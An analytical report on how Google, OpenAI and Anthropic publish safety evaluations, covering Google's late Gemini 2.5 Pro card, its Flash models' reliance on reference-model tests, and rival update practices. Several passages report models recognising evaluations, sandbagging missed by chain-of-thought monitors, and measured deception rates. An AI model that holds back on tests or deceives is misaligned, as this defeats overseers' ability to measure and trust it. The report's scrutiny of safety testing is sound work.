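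It is less clear than the letter suggests that Google broke its commitments. In its background document, PauseAI accused the company of violating the spirit of one Seoul commitment, to assess a model's risks before deployment, and of explicitly violating another, to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. Google said it had tested the model internally before deployment, and the first commitment calls for external tests only "as appropriate". Neither commitment sets a deadline for publication.

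The second accusation is better supported. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the UK or US government institutes had tested the model. Google did not answer, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute. On 28 April it mentioned "third-party external testers" in the model card without naming them. According to PauseAI, Google did not publish any report up to June in which it named the testers or said whether governments had taken part. An explanation loses much of its value if it comes after people have been using the model for months.

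A Google DeepMind spokesperson eventually told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google gave the institute access only after the release on 25 March. The institute therefore could not look for problems before the public had the model, though doing so is a large part of its purpose. TIME did not report when the other testers received the model.

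Google maintained that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". This was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that UK AISI tested the model before release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also reported that Google stood by its testing and reporting. None of these replies included the timeline that the signatories had asked for.

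### What the government answered

Ministers had avoided the question before the letter appeared. In June an MP asked whether the technology secretary would hold discussions with Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. The government replied on 2 July that it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to parliamentary records republished in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). It added that the AI Security Institute had ongoing discussions with all the major developers, and it praised Google's latest safety framework. In reply to another question, about what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the minister Feryal Clark repeated that answer word for word on 7 July and gave no assessment.

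Viscount Colville of Culross, who later signed the letter, raised the case in the House of Lords on 21 July. He told peers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that companies had agreed at Bletchley not to release frontier models without a safety card. That overstates their promise, since the White House and Seoul texts call for public reporting but do not make release conditional on it. He asked whether such cases increased the pressure to require safety testing by law. Lord Vallance, the science minister, described the work of the AI Security Institute and promised vigilance, but he did not mention Google or commit the government to compulsory tests. He said that a wider AI bill needed a consultation first and that it would be wrong to rush.

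This was a more cautious position than Labour had taken in opposition. According to TIME, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the letter, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the press was reporting that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay closer to the Trump administration.

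The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, answered a question about making pre-release testing compulsory. According to Parallel Parliament, he said the institute tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 since November 2023.

Google may have changed its practice with its next generation of models. According to a question in January 2026, DeepMind had given the institute access to Gemini 3 before its release. The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan refused to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The refusal is understandable, but it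 means the public usually has to rely on the company rather than the government to learn whether the company has kept its word about outside testing, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two of the letter's signatories, Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws and Sir Desmond Swayne, had a chance to question Google that month, when its global head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, appeared before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025), has the wrong year at the top. Walden said that Google launches products only when it has been able to assess and reduce their risks, and that model cards are meant for a more technical audience. Nobody asked her about the late card. Her description of the audience is fair, but it hardly justifies a delay, since researchers and journalists read the cards and report what they find.

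Narayan appeared before the same committee on 25 February 2026. Another signatory, Baroness Chakrabarti, put it to him that Britain has a system for approving medicines before they go on the market but none for AI. He replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the institute's voluntary work covers the period before. Asked about giving the institute a basis in law, he said, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that its access to unreleased models was unmatched anywhere in the world and that he saw no reason to reform it. The institute may well have better access than its counterparts in other countries, but it did not get Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the best model available, until the model was publicly available.

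### Other companies with late, short or missing reports

OpenAI also published a system card late. It released deep research in February 2025 and published the card 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch. Deep research had scored higher than GPT-4.5 on several of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, but only GPT-4.5 had a card on the day it launched.

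xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. TIME was still reporting its absence on 29 August, at least four weeks later. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4 that spring, but Kahn and Nolan found it similar in length and detail to Google's first card, and safety researchers criticised it too. A thin report matters more for a model like Llama 4, because Meta lets people download the weights. Anyone can then fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards, and Meta can't call it back.

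Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that these other cases also concerned his organisation, and that it had focused on Google because DeepMind is in London. Google was not the worst offender on disclosure, since its expanded card gave results for every area in its safety framework when OpenAI had published no such results for GPT-4.1.

Together with GPT-4.1, these cases involve four leading developers within about six months. They don't show how often companies fail to report on time, because journalists cover the failures and rarely count the releases that went as promised. OpenAI's own record was mixed, since it published system cards for o3 and GPT-5 on the day of release that same year.

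The critics blamed competition. Wachter told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first and best, and that safety standards were slipping across the industry. Nolan and Kahn also saw a political cause, noting that the Trump administration had withdrawn Biden's executive order on AI and that Vice President JD Vance had argued at the Paris summit in February 2025 for putting growth ahead of safety. All five cases came after the change of government, which fits that explanation. But companies were also releasing models faster than before, and a safety team that can't keep up would produce late reports regardless of who was president.

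## Gemini Flash models: relying on tests of an earlier model

Between December 2025 and September 2026, Google released five models in its Flash line, the faster and cheaper alternative to its Pro models, and published a model card for each. Four of the five cards reported no new results for most of the dangers in Google's safety framework, including biological weapons. Google argued instead that it had already tested an earlier model, which had not reached a dangerous level, and that the new one was no more dangerous. OpenAI had similarly defended GPT-4.1 by comparing it with o3. Google's argument is easier to examine because the company published it for each model and had set out the rule behind it in advance.

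### Critical capability levels and the safety buffer

The rule comes from Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The framework centers on the critical capability levels (CCLs) that Google had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. For example, a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Other CCLs cover hacking, manipulation and the automation of AI research.

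Google uses early warning evaluations to measure how close a model is to a CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that for CBRN weapons these include multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming sessions in which experts try to get more useful help from the model than they could find on the web. Google doesn't run the full set on every model. It sets an alert threshold below each CCL, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap a "safety buffer". If a model scores below the threshold, Google can use that result to clear the models it develops before the next round of tests. It runs these rounds at fixed intervals, or sooner if it detects a significant jump in capability.

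Suppose a CCL lies at 100 on some scale, the alert threshold is at 80, and a Google model scores 78. If Google's models gain at most 15 points between rounds of tests, a later model can reach 93 at most, and Google can release it without repeating the tests. If they can gain 25 points, a later model could pass the CCL without anyone noticing. The buffer between the threshold and the CCL is wide enough only if it exceeds the most progress Google could make between tests. Outsiders can't check this for CBRN weapons, because the cards don't include where the alert threshold lies or how long Google waits between tests.

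The buffer may also have become thinner. In 2025 Google described its alert thresholds as well below the CCLs, but it says in the glossary to the current framework that it sets them "marginally earlier". A thin buffer is a problem when models improve quickly. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for them.

Once a model crosses an alert threshold, Google can no longer rely on the buffer to show that later models are below the CCL. In the example, a model that scores 90 is only ten points short of the CCL, and the next one might reach it. Google also has to assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. Google's models had been above the alert threshold for hacking since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so from then on it needed fresh tests or another argument to show that a new Gemini model was below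 the CCL for hacking.

### Which models Google tests in full

Google has changed its position on which models need the full set of tests. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, said the company intended to evaluate its "most powerful frontier models" regularly, as well as any of them that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It did not tie the tests to a release. For a model that had reached a CCL, it required an internal body to approve the safety argument, but only before "general availability", a term that seems to exclude experimental versions such as the first public Gemini 2.5 Pro.

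Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, was stricter. Google committed to assessing each new frontier model for its first external deployment, and a public experimental release would count as one. It would also assess later versions that had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", until it retired the model or released a more capable one.

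Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current one, on 17 April 2026. It no longer has that time limit, but it adds a second condition for retesting a later version of a model. Google must also believe that the gain in capability could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The change is sensible up to a point, since a model that has only become much better at reading charts doesn't need a new round of weapons tests. However, Google has to judge whether a gain is dangerous before it runs the tests that measure danger. It may use lighter versions of those tests to help decide, but it has not promised to.

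Version 3.1 also defines a frontier model as one whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A Flash model that rivals the best Pro model could therefore be either a new frontier model, which Google must assess in full, or a later version of an old one, which it may not have to assess in full. The cards describe the Flash models as additions to the Gemini 3 series. Each card names the model its Flash model is based on, and all of them are ultimately based on Gemini 3 Pro. Only Google knows how much new training went into each Flash model.

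Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons and another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round oversight and work out the circumstances it is running in. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new levels but finds that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. It also objects that Google doesn't say who can block a release or when it will bring in outside experts. These complaints are reasonable, because the rule leaves so much to the judgement of Google's staff.

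### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.6 Flash

The table shows what Google reported about severe dangers for each model in the series, by the month of the card or report.

| Model | Date | Basis for saying that it reached no CCL | New tests reported | CBRN alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Tests, many of them on an earlier version | All risk areas | Not reached |
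| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Less capable than 3 Pro | None | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Its own tests | All risk areas | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | No material gain over 3.1 Pro in the risk areas | Hacking | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | No material gain over 3.1 Pro in the risk areas | Hacking | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own tests | All risk areas | Reached |
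| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | No material gain over 3.7 Flash in the risk areas | None | Not reported |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first reference model in the series. Google found that it gave accurate information about CBRN weapons but generally lacked the detail or novelty that an attacker would need. Outside testers agreed that it might save time for people with technical training but was little help, or even a hindrance, to people without it. It did reach the alert threshold for hacking by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older set, but it completed none of the 13 in a newer set.

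Some of this evidence already came from other models. Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on a similar but earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the final version with it and ran only limited extra tests. The outside testers also tested an earlier version. Google considered a laboratory trial in which novices attempted steps in a biological threat scenario, some with AI models and some with only the internet, but the Gemini model in that trial was 2.5 Pro.

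In December, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) used the simplest form of the argument. It described Gemini 3 Flash as "less capable" than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached no CCL, so Google relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results and reported no new ones. This is fairly convincing, because Google built 3 Flash from 3 Pro, and a weaker model built from a tested one is unlikely to have a dangerous skill that the tested one lacks.

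Google fully tested its next Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It stayed below every alert threshold except the one for hacking, but it was clearly stronger than 3 Pro. Its average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance. In one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution ran in 94. Google also called the model's answers on CBRN weapons "highly accurate and actionable", though still too incomplete at critical stages. It had described 3 Pro's answers as only occasionally actionable.

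By May 2026 Google could no longer say that its new Flash model was the less capable one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the card for that model, instead says that 3.5 Flash has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance "with respect to Frontier Safety" compared with 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), published two months later, uses almost the same sentence. The scores below come from the Flash cards and are percentages, except for the knowledge-work test, which uses a chess-style rating.

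| Test | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 54.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 | Not given |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (longer software tasks) | 12 | 37 | 49 | 65.3 |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (working in a command line) | 73.8 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 85.8 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6 | 49.7 | 63.9 | Not given |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 76.2 | 78.4 | 83.0 | Not given |
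| GDPval-AA v2 (knowledge work, rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 | 1525 |
| MRCR v2, 128k (finding details in long texts) | 84.9 | 77.3 | 91.8 | 97.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 44.4 | 40.2 | Not given | Not given |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1 | 72.1 | Not given | Not given |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than 3.1 Pro on 10 of the 13 results that its card gives for both. Several of these leads are too small to mean much. Three were less than one percentage point, and Google's figure for 3.1 Pro on Terminal-bench changed by more than that between May (70.3%) and July (73.8%). Other leads were large, such as 57.9% against 43.0% in financial analysis. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam, the abstract puzzles and one of the two long-text results.

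Google's claim was plausible in May because the new model was better at carrying out tasks but somewhat worse at answering hard academic questions. Help with a biological weapon probably depends more on scientific knowledge than on the ability to do tasks such as spreadsheet work.

The claim was harder to accept in July. Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten of the results that its card gives for both, although Google left out Humanity's Last Exam and the abstract puzzles, where 3.5 Flash had trailed 3.1 Pro. It scored four times as high as 3.1 Pro on the longer software tasks. It also scored 63.9% to 3.1 Pro's 42.6% on MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, a skill close to one of the framework's risk areas.

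Google can fairly reply that general benchmarks are not the tests it uses to judge severe risks, and that the CCLs for AI research are very high. One requires a model to have sped up AI progress well beyond its historical rate, and the other requires it to be able to do all the work of any of Google's teams that improve AI, at about the same cost. A model can become much better at machine-learning engineering and still be far from either. But this reply supports the conclusion that 3.6 Flash had reached no CCL better than the statement that there had been no material increase. Google could have strengthened both claims with a new RE-Bench score, but the card does not include one.

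The claim about biology is even harder to check. Google's card for 3.6 Flash lists no biology or chemistry benchmarks. The card for 3.7 Flash, published a month later, gives some biology scores for 3.6 Flash but none for 3.1 Pro, its reference model. Readers of the cards therefore cannot compare the two models on biology, where a mistake could kill the most people.

Google did run new hacking tests on both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold for that skill. It reported only that each model remained below the critical capability level (CCL), and gave no scores. In 2025, it had listed how many hacking challenges Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at each difficulty level.

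Shortly before the release of 3.6 Flash, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company would not launch a model that had reached a CCL without appropriate safeguards, and that no model had yet reached one. She cited tests that Google runs throughout development, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Google may well have had unpublished results for the newer models, but in late July Google DeepMind's website listed only one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro. To find the evidence behind 3.6 Flash, a reader had to follow its card to the 3.1 Pro card, and then to the 3 Pro report.

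### What the full test of Gemini 3.7 Flash found

Google fully tested the next Flash model and published the results in August in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card that links to a separate report on the tests. The card does not explain why this model needed a full assessment when 3.6 Flash did not, but Google described 3.7 Flash as having improvements to its "core reasoning foundation".

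Gemini 3.7 Flash reached no critical or tracked level, but it did reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which 3.1 Pro had not. Experts got modestly more help from it than from the web, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level because its average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

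It also reached the alert threshold for hacking, as its predecessors had, but stayed below the thresholds for manipulation and AI research. In the situational awareness tests, it did better than 3.1 Pro and could tell when it was being tested, but it could not get around the tests' restrictions.

The model cards don't show that Gemini 3.6 Flash had already crossed the CBRN alert threshold unnoticed in July. Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than 3.6 Flash on everything in its card except reading charts. On LABBench2, a set of practical biology research tasks, it scored 82.1% to the older model's 76.1%. A gain of that size could have taken 3.7 Flash over the threshold.

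The alert threshold may have changed between the two tests. Google tested 3.1 Pro under version 3.0 of its framework and 3.7 Flash under version 3.1. The wording of the CBRN critical capability level (CCL) stayed the same, but Google can adjust the alert threshold below it. An earlier revision had made a visible difference. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of 2.5 Pro that reasons for longer, crossed the CBRN alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google then revised its method to give more weight to real-world harm. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, even though it outperformed Deep Think on a set of biology questions.

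The August results offer some support for Google's conclusion about Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash was stronger in almost every respect and still reached no CCL, so 3.6 Flash had very probably not reached one either. That includes AI research, where the jump on MLE-Bench had cast the most doubt on Google's conclusion.

Nobody outside Google can tell whether that model, or even 3.5 Flash, had already crossed the alarm threshold for CBRN weapons. If either had, Google would have had to prepare a response plan weeks or months earlier than it did. The delay probably did little harm, since Google had already strengthened the CBRN safeguards for 3.6 Flash. But the public learned that a Gemini 3 model had crossed the threshold only when Google next ran the full tests on one.

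In the August card, Google also says that 3.7 Flash came close enough to the severe level to trigger an alert but did not reach the tracked level, which covers less serious harm. Readers would expect a model to reach the lower level first. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because an alert is an early warning, whereas Google decides whether a model has reached the tracked level after weighing all the evidence. But as the GovAI reviewer pointed out, Google hasn't explained where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, so readers can't tell how far below either level the model was.

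### Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon

Google returned to the shorter method almost at once. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list on the company's website, dates the 3.8 Flash card 2 September. Android Authority noted that the model was the third Flash release in six weeks. It came about three weeks after 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported that the company's assessments had found no material gain over 3.7 Flash in the risk areas, and that the new model was therefore unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level.

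For CBRN weapons and hacking, the safety buffer could not justify relying on 3.7 Flash's tests, because that model had crossed both alert thresholds. Google's case therefore depended entirely on 3.8 Flash being similar to 3.7 Flash. It probably was, given how little time had passed, and version 3.1 of the framework allows this argument. But Google had responded to the hacking alert for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash by testing each model again. It reported no such test for 3.8 Flash, which it promoted partly for its better software engineering, a skill that overlaps with hacking.

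Google announced a second version at the same time, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which specialises in finding and repairing security flaws. Kevin Bankston had worried about this kind of specialised version in 2025. A model that can find a flaw to fix it can also help someone exploit it. Google limited access to members of its Fairwind Program for trusted defenders, which reduces that danger considerably.

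The company took a similar approach with its next generation, Gemini 4 Argon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was giving the model first to a select group in the same programme. Its model card is dated 13 October. Under version 3.1, Google may skip the full assessment for a small, low-risk release to trusted testers if an internal body accepts the remaining risk. That is a much better reason for a delay than the "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was open to all free users. Even so, one careless or dishonest vetted user could do considerable damage with a model that lacks its usual guardrails.

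Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers the critical and tracked levels separately, describes outside testing for CBRN weapons, hacking and manipulation, and examines how well the model's safeguards resist jailbreaks. It also assesses how much AI research is now done by AI, and finds no significant speed-up of the whole process, although people now leave some parts to AI. The report broadly fits Google's 2025 plan to publish a detailed report for each model family. Gemini 4 Argon also gives Google a new reference model, with far more published evidence than 3.1 Pro had.

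### What the argument depends on

A developer that relies on a reference model argues that the tested model was some way short of the dangerous level and the new model is only a little more capable, so the new model is short of that level too. This reasoning is sound if the developer knows the size of both gaps and the first is clearly larger. EU rules also let developers rely on a similar model under certain conditions. For the Flash models, Google published neither gap for CBRN weapons, so it matters more whether the argument's assumptions hold.

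The reference model has to be suitable, with recent and thorough tests of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a reasonable choice in May and a weaker one in July. Google said in both cards that it had tested 3.1 Pro because it was the "most generally capable" model at the time of publication, but by July Google's own table gave little support for that claim. The tests of 3.1 Pro also dated from February, before the tracked levels existed. In the cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, Google claimed only that the models were unlikely to reach a critical level, and did not mention the new CBRN level. Gemini 3.7 Flash was a better reference for 3.8 Flash in that Google had tested it only weeks earlier, under the current framework. But it was closer to the critical level for CBRN weapons, which left less room for 3.8 Flash to improve without reaching that level.

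Errors in the tests of a reference model also carry over to every model that relies on them. A model that recognises a test might hold back, and its score would then understate what it can do. There is no evidence that 3.7 Flash held back, but it could tell when it was being tested. The Argon report has a section on the danger of a model holding back in the CBRN tests.

The developer must also compare the two models on the skills relevant to the risk being assessed. Showing that the new model is no better at mathematics doesn't establish that it is no better at helping with biological weapons, and a large gain in coding doesn't prove that it is better at helping with them. Google says it compared the models in the relevant areas, but it published its conclusion without the results.

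The comparison should also include price, at least for hacking risk. Google judges that risk partly by how much a model would reduce the cost of a major attack, and it considered running costs when it tested 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.6 Flash cost $7.50 per million output tokens at release, compared with $12 for 3.1 Pro, and Google later halved the price until the end of 2026. A cheaper new model with the same skills as its reference model could therefore be more useful to an attacker with limited money.

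Finally, small differences between models must not add up to a large one. If a company compares each model only with the one before it and allows a gain of up to five points each time, after six releases the latest model could be 30 points ahead of the last one tested.

This has happened with medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer can sell many types of device without a clinical trial by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared the same way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, back through dozens of earlier devices over several decades. The hip had not been through a clinical trial when the regulator cleared it. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after records from England and Wales showed that about one patient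 in eight needed another operation within five years.

Google's rule guards against this better than the American rule for implants did. Under version 3.1, Google has to compare a new model version with the last one it assessed in full, not just with the one before. It compared 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro rather than 3.5 Flash, and the full test of 3.7 Flash then provided a new baseline for later comparisons. For severe dangers, every Flash model was either tested or compared directly with a tested model.

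The rule doesn't cover everyday safety, such as whether a model produces forbidden content. From 3.5 Flash onwards, Google's human testers compared each Flash model with 3.1 Pro on problems outside Google's strict policies, and found nothing egregious. In its automated safety tests, Google compares each Flash model only with its predecessor. On the automated test of safety in many languages, the failure rate fell by 5.45 percentage points from 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash and by 0.48 points in the next version. It then rose by 5.4 points in 3.8 Flash, reversing nearly all of the earlier improvement. Google called this a slight regression. It doesn't publish the underlying rates, and it warns readers not to compare results between model cards because it keeps changing the tests, so readers can't tell whether 3.8 Flash is safer than 3.5 Flash in languages other than English.

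## Short updates and substitute tests: options between a full report and none

A model released a few weeks after its predecessor may differ from it only slightly, so repeating every test would mostly reproduce earlier results. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, and Google published its reasoning but few new results for most of its Flash models. For most of their releases since GPT-4.1, OpenAI and Anthropic have published more than this but less than a complete report. The two companies differ over how much a model has to change before they test it again and how much of the evidence they put in one place.

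### When a new assessment is due

Anthropic used to set numerical thresholds for when a model needed testing. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. In October 2024, it loosened the rule to require a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the risk areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used a time limit for the second condition because it had no good way to measure how much such improvements add to a model's capabilities.

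Suppose that each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The third model after a fully assessed one has about 3.4 times its effective compute, and the fourth, at 5.1 times, needs its own assessment. Like Google's current rule, this one kept small increases from adding up unnoticed for long. OpenAI's old framework was stricter on paper, since the second model would already have passed the doubling the framework gave as an example.

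Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. Anthropic judged that it met neither of the policy's conditions for requiring a full assessment, but tested it anyway and published the results as an addendum to the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic had written down its threshold in advance, so it had a better excuse for publishing nothing than OpenAI had with GPT-4.1 that April.

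Anthropic changed the rule again in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the risk assessment for a later model, the company now gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more to its overall risk. Version 3.0 also introduced regular Risk Reports and requires Anthropic to discuss how a new model affects the previous report if the model is "significantly more capable". Claude Mythos Preview, the first model assessed this way, easily met that standard. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6.

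Anthropic also tested several later models that did not qualify as easily. It ran new tests on weapons, AI research and misalignment before concluding that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 in June, but found that the model's alignment risk (the risk that it pursues aims of its own) was very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. This is a good reason to test such models, because a company that looked only at whether Sonnet 5 advanced the frontier would have missed the increase.

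A finding that little has changed also depends on which risks the company looks at. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on the grounds that it was not substantially different from Opus 4.6 on any key risk. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz noted that the list of key risks still didn't include hacking, even though Mythos had made it an obvious candidate. The omission probably mattered little here, since he found Opus 4.6 and 4.7 similarly capable at hacking.

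### Opus 5.5 and the Risk Report

For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic combined new tests, a comparison with Mythos 5.1 and an older document. Opus 5.5 was at least as good as Mythos 5.1 at hacking and level or slightly ahead in AI research, so Anthropic could not simply argue that the new model was weaker. It used the comparison to interpret its new results on biological weapons.

Some of the new evidence on AI research came from an outside evaluator, METR. One of its tasks was a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR called its evaluation preliminary, but needed only two weeks' access to the model, so even the three-week gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 didn't rule out new outside tests.

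Anthropic took its overall rating of alignment risk from the August 2026 Risk Report. Keeping the argument in one document makes sense, since much of it concerns the company's monitoring and security and applies to several models, but a reader of the card gets the rating without most of the reasoning. In July, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that it had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low", and by September it was describing the risk as "low". Readers have to go to the Risk Report to learn why the rating changed.

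### What OpenAI tests again

OpenAI released its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* with GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. OpenAI mostly referred readers to its GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards for safeguards, but carried over little else. It ran new tests on forbidden content, jailbreaks, invented facts, deception and bias, and on all three areas of severe risk in its Preparedness Framework.

The new tests revealed problems that the old cards could not have shown. GPT-5.2 Instant, the quicker of the two main versions, resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor. OpenAI blamed some of the errors on its automated grader but thought the rest reflected a real decline in how the model handled some illicit requests. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version, was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer about a missing image. OpenAI traced this partly to prompts with strict instructions, such as replying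 only with a whole number.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Reusing a High rating is cautious because, if the rating is too high, the result is that users face unnecessary safeguards. A company that reuses a finding of safety may leave out protections that the new model needs.

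OpenAI did not publish results on how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading GPT-5.2 Thinking's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, until 24 April 2026, more than four months after the model's release. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking. In tests of sandbagging, where a model does worse than it could, OpenAI found what appeared to be genuine cases that the monitor had missed. The December card had used monitors of this kind to report that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real conversations. The missed cases don't disprove that figure, but they are a reason to think it may be too low. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 when it published these results.

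The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 was longer. The original *GPT-5.6 System Card* covered three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. In August OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company kept the safeguards from the original card but tested the new versions again for weapons, hacking and AI research, and added tests of how they treat teenagers. It sensibly ran the everyday safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use and where a model may be least careful, and the capability tests at the highest, where a model may be most dangerous.

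OpenAI reported that the new Sol did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model in long simulated conversations about self-harm, scoring 0.901 against 0.967. It released the model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad answers, and said it would continue monitoring. Readers can dispute that decision only because OpenAI reran the test and published both scores.

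### When one model stands in for another

In April 2026 OpenAI relied on a substitute more openly. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also covers GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with a setting that lets it do more computation in parallel before answering. OpenAI treated the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

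This is a much safer substitution than Google's for the Flash models, because the two versions have had the same training. But the exception for risks that the setting could change is important, because extra computation can bring out abilities that the ordinary version rarely shows. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off a CBRN alert that Google had not reported for 2.5 Pro.

A company can also change the product around a model without changing the model. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, and described them in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report partly because the model introduced no new way of interacting with it. By that standard, dots needed a safety document, which the appendix provided.

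GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out on the same day as that appendix, is a less clear case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised "near-Astra intelligence" for a fifth of Astra's standard price and included a section on deploying the model safely. But the Astra card's change log, which lists the appendices for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots, has no entry for GPT-6.1 Sol. Of OpenAI's 2026 releases, it is the most likely to have come out without a card, though OpenAI may have published the results elsewhere.

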